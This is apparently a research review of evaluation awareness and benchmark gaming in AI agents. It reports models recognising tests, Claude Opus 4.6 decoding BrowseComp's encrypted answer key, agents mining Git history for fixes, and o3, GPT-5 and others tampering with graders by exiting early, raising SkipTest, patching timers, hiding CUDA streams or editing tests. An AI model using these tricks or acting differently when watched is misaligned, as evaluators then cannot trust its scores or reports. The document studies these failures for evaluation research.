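A model with a high AUC can still often be wrong when it calls something a test. If the model in the example above labels anything scoring above 0.5 a test, it catches two of the three tests and mislabels neither real conversation. If a leading question then raises every score by 0.3, the model catches all three tests but mislabels one of the two real conversations. The AUC stays at 0.83 because the order of the scores has not changed. Li and colleagues chose AUC partly because a question that mentions evaluation may raise a model's scores for tests and real conversations alike.

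The data suggest that models often suspect real sessions of being tests. When six models judged genuine coding sessions using two fixed questions, about half of their answers called the session a test.

False alarms matter more when tests are rare. Suppose a model labels 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. If half of its conversations are tests, four out of five of those labels are correct. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only about one label in 250 is correct.

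Models seem to raise the possibility that they are being tested much less often when nobody asks. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply. Another model then searched Sol's written reasoning for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The rate was very low in these conversations but much higher in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks.

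This comparison suggests that unprompted remarks about testing are less prone to false alarms than answers to a direct question. However, the two results come from different models, and a model may have suspicions it does not write down. OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

### Guessing the purpose and naming the benchmark

Needham and colleagues also asked models what each evaluation was testing for, and the models did far better than chance on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a less direct method. Researchers gave the model transcripts of safety tests and had it write the user's next message instead of its own. Writing as the user, the model sometimes announced that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.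 When the researchers had the model analyse transcripts, it often checked personal conversations for flattery and role-play for deception, as a tester plausibly might.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that the model was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A sandbagging test has to hide its purpose to work, whereas the questions in a maths benchmark make its purpose obvious. High scores on ordinary benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise the purpose of a disguised test.

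Neither Needham and colleagues nor Li and colleagues asked models to name the benchmark, and the evidence on whether models can do so comes mainly from individual cases. In 2025, METR reported that GPT-5 had correctly identified a task as one of METR's. Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, while taking it. These cases show that models sometimes recognise a test, but not how often, because wrong guesses are less likely to attract attention.

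The closest laboratory evidence is the experiment by Imran and colleagues, in which GPT-4o could name an invented chatbot from its replies only when the clue was obvious. A direct test would mix tasks from several benchmarks with new tasks in the same styles, then ask a model which benchmark each one came from. The new tasks would show how often the model names a benchmark only because a task resembles the ones in it.

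### What models write about being tested

Companies initially measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentioned being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 also rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to having trained the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts. Testing is one possible motive for a prompt that seems designed to provoke bad behaviour.

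Some safety tests have become unusable because models recognise them so often. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often wrote that it was in a test and Anthropic assumed it was usually aware of this even when it didn't say so (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025).

In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the newer model may recognise tests less often or may only say so less often. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, it found even lower rates of 3.2% when the model started from scratch and 9% when it took over work in which sabotage had already begun.

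OpenAI, by contrast, measured slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. The results need not conflict, because OpenAI used different tests and a broader definition. For example, a model could write less about alignment tests and more about unit tests. Reasoning about unit tests is more relevant to benchmark gaming.

OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model writes out reasoning about the test much like a contaminated one. It also tracks how often this reasoning appears during training, in case it stops appearing in readable form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports metagaming and advises readers to consider evaluation awareness when interpreting its alignment results.

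A model does not have to mention a test to game it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 mentioned tests much less than its predecessor but cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated.

### Looking for unspoken awareness

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out what the model does not write down. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Researchers use a linear probe to look for a direction in those numbers that separates one kind of text from another.

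Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt and averaged the differences:

v = average of (activation for real use − activation for a test)

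The score for a new prompt is how far its activation extends along v. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for real use and (1, 1) for tests. The averages differ only in the first number, so v would point along that number. A new prompt at (1.2, 4) would score 1.2 and look like a test, while one at (2.8, 0) would score 2.8 and look like real use.

The researchers tested probes on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, comparing real chat messages with questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At its best layer, each model's probe had an AUC above 0.7. Random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way, which suggests that the result is specific to the contrast between users and evaluators. However, choosing the best layer overstates the probe's performance, and some layers scored below chance. MASK questions also differ from chat messages in subject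 and style, so the probe may partly reflect those differences.

The models rarely mentioned a test. A grader model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead to a mention. The correlation between its scores and these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for random directions.

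Heidari and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Pushing towards the "test" side made three of the four models they steered mention testing more. On the grading model's scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by at most about 0.7 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether it is in a test. Pushing a model towards the idea of evaluators could make it mention them either way.

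The study also suggests that pretraining alone teaches a model something about what tests look like. The developers of the Olmo models publish versions from several stages of training, and the probe already worked to some extent on versions that had only been through pretraining. The probe worked better after fine-tuning on example conversations, then levelled off. Later training can add to the ability. Li and colleagues cite work in which metagaming appeared in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities.

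Anthropic inspected Claude Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports very high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested in a contrived blackmail scenario. However, the scoring could overstate these rates. Researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response as aware if the oracle mentioned a test at any of them. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of points, independently, it would flag about 64% of responses from a model with no awareness.

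Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using tests in which the model has long conversations with an automated auditor. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that card, gives the results for each turn of the conversation, and its figures are revealing:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
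| Written remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Internal signs were about six times as common as written remarks, so counting only remarks would miss most of the awareness this method finds. But the method found clear internal signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model wrote about a test, so either it misses many cases or some of the remarks did not reflect what it measures.

The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) as reporting evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. A transcript counts only if internal evidence links the awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse.

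### From recognition to use

A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. In one study it covers, written remarks about testing had only a limited effect on behaviour.

Researchers can measure the effect of test awareness by steering a model to suppress its internal signs of awareness and rerunning the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, and one of the four directions it used moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Bad behaviour stayed close to zero in three more contrived scenarios, including one about blackmail. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that suppressing unrelated features caused similar but weaker changes, so some of the effect came from the steering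 itself. Neither model's score on two sets of biology questions changed significantly. However, those questions offered little opportunity for gaming, so the result may not apply to a coding agent that can access the tests.

Awareness of being tested can also reduce gaming. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader on an ordinary coding task, so it may have avoided only the shortcuts that looked like traps.

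A model has a more direct reason to think about the grader during training. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments especially open to grader hacking. In 6%, the model was trying to exploit the grader. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, such as the caveats it added, rather than the code itself.

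The more specifically a model recognises a test, the more relevant knowledge it can use. An agent that realises only that it is being tested can use general knowledge about grading, such as the likelihood of hidden tests. If it recognises SWE-bench, it can also use what it knows about where that benchmark's answers are stored. If it recognises the individual bug, it may remember the fix.

The name of a benchmark alone can help a model recall its contents. Golchin and Surdeanu found that GPT-4 recited a WNLI item exactly only after they had named the dataset. An agent that recognises its benchmark doesn't need to be given the name, and it can search for the benchmark if it has a web browser.

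## Finding published answers during a test

An agent that can search the web may be able to look up a benchmark's answers instead of remembering them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, use the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search made during the test returns clues to the answer that come from the test itself, typically a copy of the question with the answer beside it. Search-time contamination is easier to study than contamination in training data, because the harness can log every search the agent makes and every page it opens.

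Suppose a benchmark question asks which botanist first described a certain moss. An agent might type the question into a search engine and find a copy of the benchmark, including the answer, among the results. It can find this copy without knowing anything about benchmarks, but it still has to choose whether to use the answer.

Another agent might suspect that such an odd question comes from a test. It would then search for tests with questions in that style, find the page where the creators published their data, and look up its question in the file, a strategy that requires knowledge of benchmarks.

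An agent that finds a published answer by accident and one that searches for it deliberately submit the same answer, so a tester can tell them apart only by reading the logs. An accidental find depends mostly on the search tool and the number of copies online, while a deliberate search also depends on what the model knows and tends to do.

### Stumbling on a leaked answer

Han and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address:

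| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

These counts are rough. The check misses copies on other websites, and it doesn't confirm that a page contained the question and its answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looks only for the letters "hle", so a Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address would count as a match.

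Access controls had not prevented the leaks. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face require permission to open, but users had uploaded unrestricted copies, some with the canary string removed.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. In one log, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in an uploaded dataset and chose the dataset's. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

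CAISI later summarised this as a 15% drop in performance, without mentioning that the figure covers only the contaminated questions. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions, the score for the whole benchmark falls by about half a point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). That could change the ranking of two closely matched agents but not much else.

Agents may also find answers on sites other than Hugging Face. In another experiment, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, with the clearest drop for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. That benchmark had been public for only a few months, and few of its answers should depend on such recent pages, so the drop plausibly came from losing access to copies and discussions of the test. However, Perplexity's date filter relies on incomplete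 information about pages, so it may also have removed useful older ones. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even without search, presumably because the models could already answer most of the questions.

Whether an agent finds published answers also depends on its search tool. The researchers tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. This is not evidence that the models would have ignored an answer if they had seen one.

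Exam questions have spread much further online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model check whether the pages the agent opened gave the answer. The pages gave the answer for about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark built from medical exams, and for between 1% and 8% in each of the other sets, including under 3% for MedQA, which is also based on exams. But Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, so one agent's rate does not reliably predict another's.

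Tongyi Deep Research answered 97.5% of MedMCQA questions correctly when a page gave the answer. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the search results included a website associated with benchmarks or exams, and 61.7% when a page contained the question but not the answer. Seeing the question again should not make it harder, so the groups of questions probably differ in difficulty, and the gaps in accuracy do not measure the effect of a leak.

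The paper's main estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, has the same weakness. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% when no suspicious website appeared in the results. The checking model found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and those three could add at most about two points to the score.

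Wang and colleagues also treat a suspicious website in the search results as a sign that the agent was looking for the benchmark. Their list of suspicious sites includes GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet, which a search engine might return for any exam-style question. A tester has to read the agent's queries and reasoning to find out what it was looking for.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and published the logs. They used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for shortcuts, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On AssistantBench, which sets multi-step research tasks on the web, they identified eight cases in which an agent had found the reference answer on Hugging Face or arXiv.

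In one case, the agent had to find which restaurant still open at 11pm on Wednesdays was closest to a Connecticut park. After 16 of its 20 permitted steps, it had found the question in a Hugging Face dataset with the answer "McDonald's". It wrote that the dataset appeared to be a benchmark for AI systems, called the answer definitive and planned a search to confirm it.

Another agent, looking for files on the dog genome, found its own task in a different benchmark's data. It wrote that it needed the actual answer, not pages containing the question, and went back to searching. The page may not have displayed an answer, so the agent's decision to move on is not clear evidence of restraint. A third agent found an arXiv summary that contained the answer to its task, but submitted nothing because it could not confirm the details.

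Kapoor and colleagues describe agents as searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, but the logs they print are less clear. The dog genome agent searched Google for the subject of its question, and the dataset came up in the results. The restaurant agent used what it found, but it is unclear from its log whether it had set out to find a benchmark.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 found the BrowseComp answers

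Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately looked for published answers while Anthropic was testing it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. In one setup, a lead agent assigned work to subagents that could search the web, open pages and run code. On two questions, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the answers. The Decoder describes the incident in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, a news report based on Anthropic's account.

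For one question, the model began with an ordinary search, processing about 30 million tokens from dozens of websites in 12 languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it examined the question itself and reasoned that anything so specific might have been written for an exam or a benchmark. It also considered that the question might have no answer and be a test of whether an AI would admit failure.

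The model first guessed that the source was GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. It checked 122 of GAIA's published questions, ruled GAIA out and worked through other benchmarks it knew. Eventually, it sent subagents to look for BrowseComp.

BrowseComp's answers are public but encrypted, and the key is in the benchmark's public code. The model found the code, obtained a copy of the answer file that its tools could read, and wrote a program to decode it. It confirmed one of the two answers with a web search and submitted the other directly.

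Nobody had told the model which benchmark it was taking, but what it had learned in training seems to have guided its search. Anthropic trained it on web text up to May 2025. GAIA dates from 2023, while the BrowseComp paper appeared only in April 2025, so the model had probably read much more about GAIA, which would explain why it tried GAIA first. It could have started out knowing little more than the names of some benchmarks and that their creators usually publish the data, because it could find the rest online.

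On 16 other questions, the model tried the same strategy and failed, for instance because it could not read the file or a website required a login. In four cases, the model abandoned its original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer, so the strategy can lower a score as well as raise it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic regards the 18 attempts as a reproducible pattern.

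In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, after an improved detection system flagged answers that the original one had missed:

| Model and setup | Answers flagged | Original score | Corrected score | How Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% | Reran the questions; 8 still correct |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% | Counted the answers as wrong |
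| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% | Reran the questions; 5 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% | Counted the answers as wrong |

Opus 4.6 decoded the answer file for only two questions, so most of its 11 flagged answers in the multi-agent setup must have come from somewhere else, probably from pages that leaked individual answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions. Opus 4.6 then lost credit for only three, which suggests that it could have answered most of them without help. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as wrong, as it did with the flagged single-agent answers, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%.

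The Decoder contrasts a rate of 0.87% for Opus 4.6 in the multi-agent setup (11 flagged answers) with 0.24% for a single agent (three). For Sonnet 4.6, the counts were 11 and nine. The difference for Opus 4.6 might suggest that agents working as a team are more likely to find leaks, but the Sonnet 4.6 counts give little support for that.

Anthropic had already taken precautions against similar leaks in Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked a list of websites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. An improved version of this review later caught three more cases, and Opus 4.6's score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

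### The public key and the missing rule

Anyone could have read the BrowseComp answers in the same way. Researchers need the key to run the benchmark, so it has to be public. The encryption is presumably there to keep readable answers out of search results and training data, not to stop a determined reader. Opus 4.6 used the published key and did not break into anything, which is a good reason not to call the episode a security breach.

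Free access to an answer file is a poor reason to accept the answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and decoding an answer file is a different skill. The model also could not have found the answers by accident, because they were encrypted and it had to look for a way to decode them. Some attempts ended at a login barrier rather than a freely available file, although The Decoder's account does not suggest that the model tried to get past one.

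A stronger defence is that Anthropic had not restricted the model's searches, which is why the company does not classify the behaviour as a security problem. A user who asks a hard question usually wants the answer and may not care where it came from. If no explicit rule forbids the behaviour, whether it counts as cheating under the UK AI Security Institute's definition depends on the task's scope.

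The model's reasoning weakens this defence. The model had already inferred that the question might come from a benchmark, and few people would think a test allows reading the answer key. But we can't tell from this case whether the model would have broken a rule against doing so. Anthropic could repeat the test with an explicit ban on searching for the benchmark. A model that had merely misjudged what was allowed should then stop searching for it.

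The labels people have given the episode reflect this uncertainty, though the score needed correcting whichever label is right. Anthropic's correction notice refers to "unintended solutions" but calls the system that found them a "cheating detection pipeline". OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, calls the behaviour a misuse of the system.

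### Fixes in a repository's later history

A coding agent may not need the web, because the fix may be in the history of the repository it is working on. Git records each saved state of a project as a commit, and its basic history command lists only the commits that led to the current state. However, the repository may also contain branches, tags and other pointers to later commits, in which case an agent that requests the history of every branch can find the fix.

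In 2025, according to CAISI, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were finding later versions of the code by searching the Git history. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove this later history from the task environments and believed it was sufficient. Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the models involved. On a task from pytest, a tool for testing Python code, an agent noticed that later versions had already fixed the bug and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

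The maintainers called the leak an ordinary bug and prepared new task environments without the later commits. They said it had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, and suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught those models to exploit it. The estimate was uncertain because they had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing runs. They also began building a website where anyone could read and search the agents' logs.

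Even after a repository's history is removed, the fix is still available on the internet. In its own SWE-bench Verified logs, CAISI found agents reading newer code on GitHub and installing newer versions of the software with a package manager. At least 0.1% of the logs contained solutions obtained in these ways.

CAISI found a similar problem with Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions. Competitors often publish walkthroughs, and agents used their coding tools to find them. In at least 0.3% of the logs, an agent succeeded this way. CAISI attributes three cases to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none among the other models it tested.

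Some coding agents look for the original pull request directly. Superconductor, which runs its own tests of coding agents, reports 12 contaminated runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. In one of its published logs, an agent uses GitHub's command-line tool to search for the issue and then for the pull request that resolved it.

Such a search is deliberate but not necessarily an attempt to cheat. A developer fixing a bug in an old version of a library would sensibly check whether a newer version had already fixed it. The agent also doesn't need to know about SWE-bench, only the common knowledge that open-source projects discuss and fix their bugs in public. The BrowseComp case is better evidence that knowledge of benchmarks matters, because looking for an answer file makes sense only if the question comes from a test.

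This overlap with ordinary work makes the leaks hard to close. Superconductor now blocks direct web access and deletes the pointers to later commits, along with traces Git keeps after a deletion. Agents can still read the earlier history, as a developer would. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a stricter harness that removes the entire history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. Cursor says it prefers tests built from private repositories, partly because agents can use their tools in them as they would in real work.

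Cursor's harness also blocks the network, except for approved package registries that supply the software a project needs. A registry may offer a newer release of the project under test that includes the fix. Unless the harness blocks those releases, an agent could install one to get the answer, as CAISI observed on SWE-bench Verified.

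## Changing the tests or the grader

Instead of looking up an answer, an agent can pass by tampering with the test. It can edit a check, switch it off, stop the timer or submit an answer that only the checks would accept. This takes much less specialised knowledge than finding BrowseComp's encrypted answers did, because most coding graders are ordinary test software that any working programmer would recognise.

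### What programmers know about graders

Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest. By default, it looks for files whose names begin with `test_` or end with `_test.py`, and projects usually keep these in a folder called `tests`. It also loads any file named `conftest.py`, where a project can change how pytest behaves. A test consists mainly of assertions, such as `assert days_between(a, b) == 31`, and fails if one of them is false. When pytest finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. Zero means success, as it has for decades in command-line programs, and a simple grader may check only this number.

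Timing scripts follow common patterns too. Most read the clock before and after running the code, then subtract. The clock is usually a standard function such as Python's `time.time`. Python lets a running program replace almost any function with another. Programmers call this monkey patching and often do it for good reasons. An agent's code can replace the clock function if it runs in the same process as the timing script.

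These conventions appear in manuals, tutorials and many public projects, so a model trained on code will know them even if it has never read about a benchmark. Gui lists three familiar ways to exploit them: changing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, and exiting early with a success code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adds more technical ones, such as overwriting the method that compares two values and using `conftest.py` to alter pytest's report.

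In the exercise about counting the days between two dates, an agent could interfere at four points:

| What the shortcut touches | Example | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Return stored numbers for the five tested pairs | The tested dates and expected results |
| The tests | Change an expected number, skip a test or exit before it runs | Where the tests are, or how the test runner reports success |
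| The measurement | If speed counts, replace the clock | How timing scripts usually work |
| The grader's reference answer | Read the correct number from memory after the grader has computed it | That the grader leaves the number within reach |

An agent normally has to see the tests to store their answers, but it could exit early or replace the clock without having seen the grader.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists skipped tests and updated expected outputs among the ways an agent may pass without doing the intended work. But developers often have to update tests when they change what a program does, and they may have good reason to skip a test on systems that lack the feature it checks. A tester therefore has to consider what the task allowed as well as which files the agent changed.

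### Test-skipping in OpenAI's training

OpenAI saw a model learn to exploit these conventions routinely during reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes two tricks that spread because they worked on many coding tasks. In one, the model's code exited with code zero before all the tests had run, and the grader recorded a pass. In the other, the code raised `SkipTest`, which Python's standard testing library records as a skipped test rather than a failure.

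Both tricks depend on general knowledge of Python, not on facts about a published benchmark. The model could have learned in pretraining what exit codes and `SkipTest` do, but it learned from the reward that using them worked. The study does not separate the effects of pretraining and the reward.

The model often wrote about these tricks in its reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cases when given that reasoning and 60% when given only the actions.

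### METR's review of o3

OpenAI's o3 also tampered with graders after training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reports reward hacking in 39 of 128 o3 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 8 cases in 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents can usually see the whole scoring function there. If so, the gap depends on what o3 could find in its environment. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

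In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. Its code searched the running grader for the correct output, which the grader had already computed, and returned that output as its own. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites another of METR's examples, in which o3 replaced the time function.

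Both tricks require knowledge of how Python programs store data and measure time, but no memory of RE-Bench. o3 could work out the rest from the scoring code. When METR asked it afterwards whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

A LessWrong post, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, tested five models on adaptations of the RE-Bench case and three other scenarios. Again, o3 cheated most, often even when the instructions forbade it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4. The test supports METR's finding about o3, but its scenarios came from earlier reports and a single model served as judge.

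### The AI CUDA Engineer

A search for high scores can also find a flaw in the grader even if no model is trying to cheat. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. It combined several language models with an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate programs, keeps the best and produces variations on them. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

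A Twitter user who examined the kernels found that some had avoided the correctness check. Sakana confirmed the problem and apologised, saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the tasks. Its statement is reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

The description fits a bug in KernelBench, the benchmark whose tasks Sakana used. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains how it worked:

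1. The grader ran the reference program and stored the correct output in the chip's memory.
2. The grader then ran the submitted kernel, which received the same block of memory for its own output.
3. A kernel that computed only part of the answer left the rest of the block unchanged, with the correct numbers still in it.
4. The grader compared the two outputs, found that they matched and passed the kernel.

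An extreme version of this kernel does nothing, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists it among the common hacks. *Kevin* fixed this by running the submitted kernel before the reference program, so that no correct answer would be in memory yet.

A later paper from Sakana describes fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and corrects the overall result. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the correction lowered the reported speedup across 200 KernelBench tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, eliminating more than three-quarters of the claimed gain.

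The search may have found the memory flaw by accident. A kernel that skips part of its work is faster, and if the grader accepts it, an evolutionary search will keep it and build on it. This can happen without any model knowing about KernelBench or understanding why the kernel passed. The published accounts do not establish whether any of the language models understood the flaw.

Reinforcement learning can find flaws in the same way. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model in training learned to create extra streams, which are separate queues of work on a graphics chip. The timer did not measure the work in those queues, so the code appeared to run 18 times faster even though the computation was no faster.

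By 2026, kernel benchmarks were checking for such tricks routinely. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from agents, 14.5% of the total. Four exploits accounted for most of them:

| Exploit | Submissions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Computes with fewer digits than the task requires and converts the result back |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | Replaces a standard function, such as `Event.elapsed_time`, with one that reports a shorter time |
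| Hidden streams | 100 | Moves work to a queue that the timer does not measure |
| Stored output | 67 | Saves the results of the correctness check and returns them during the timed runs |

Lower precision is the least clear-cut of the four exploits. Engineers often accept it for speed, but it counts as an exploit here because the task required higher precision. Without those cases, the share of rejected submissions would be about 8%.

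`Event.elapsed_time` is the usual way to time code on a graphics chip in the machine-learning library PyTorch, so an agent could guess that the grader uses it. The stream trick had also been public since *CUDA-L1* appeared in July 2025, so a newer model could have learned it in pretraining. The counts don't show whether an agent remembered the trick or worked it out.

### ImpossibleBench

In most benchmarks, someone has to inspect each suspicious pass to decide whether it was legitimate. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, which they left unchanged. They instructed agents to follow the description if the two conflicted, so no legitimate solution could pass. An agent's pass rate is therefore its cheating rate.

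They made two versions of each task. For a function that should return 4 when given 2:

- The **one-off** version changes a single expected value, so the test demands `f(2) == 5`.
- The **conflicting** version keeps the original check and adds the false one, so `f(2)` must equal both 4 and 5.

An agent can pass the one-off test with a line of code that returns 5 whenever the input is 2. No ordinary function can pass the conflicting test, so the agent has to edit the tests or write code that returns either different results on successive calls or an object that compares as equal to everything.

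Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest exercises, and for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers confirmed that both the reference solution and an empty patch failed the new SWE-bench tests. After removing invalid tasks, they had 349 in each version. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

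Agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions prohibited edits. They could also submit several times and learn which tests had failed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-4.1 seldom cheated, and the researchers had only 13 examples to classify from its runs on the conflicting tasks.

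Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off problems, or about three of 103. In the basic setup, models had no tools and could not edit the tests, so they could cheat only through the code they submitted.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one Django task, GPT-5 created an error code that compared as equal to any string. o3 wrote a comparison whose result changed once two objects had been sorted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote code that counted the test's calls to a function and returned the false answer on the second call.

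Zhong and colleagues observe that more capable models generally cheated more. But their measure counts only passes, and some of these shortcuts take considerable skill, so a weaker model might try to cheat just as often and fail. The trend also did not hold within the Claude family, where the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

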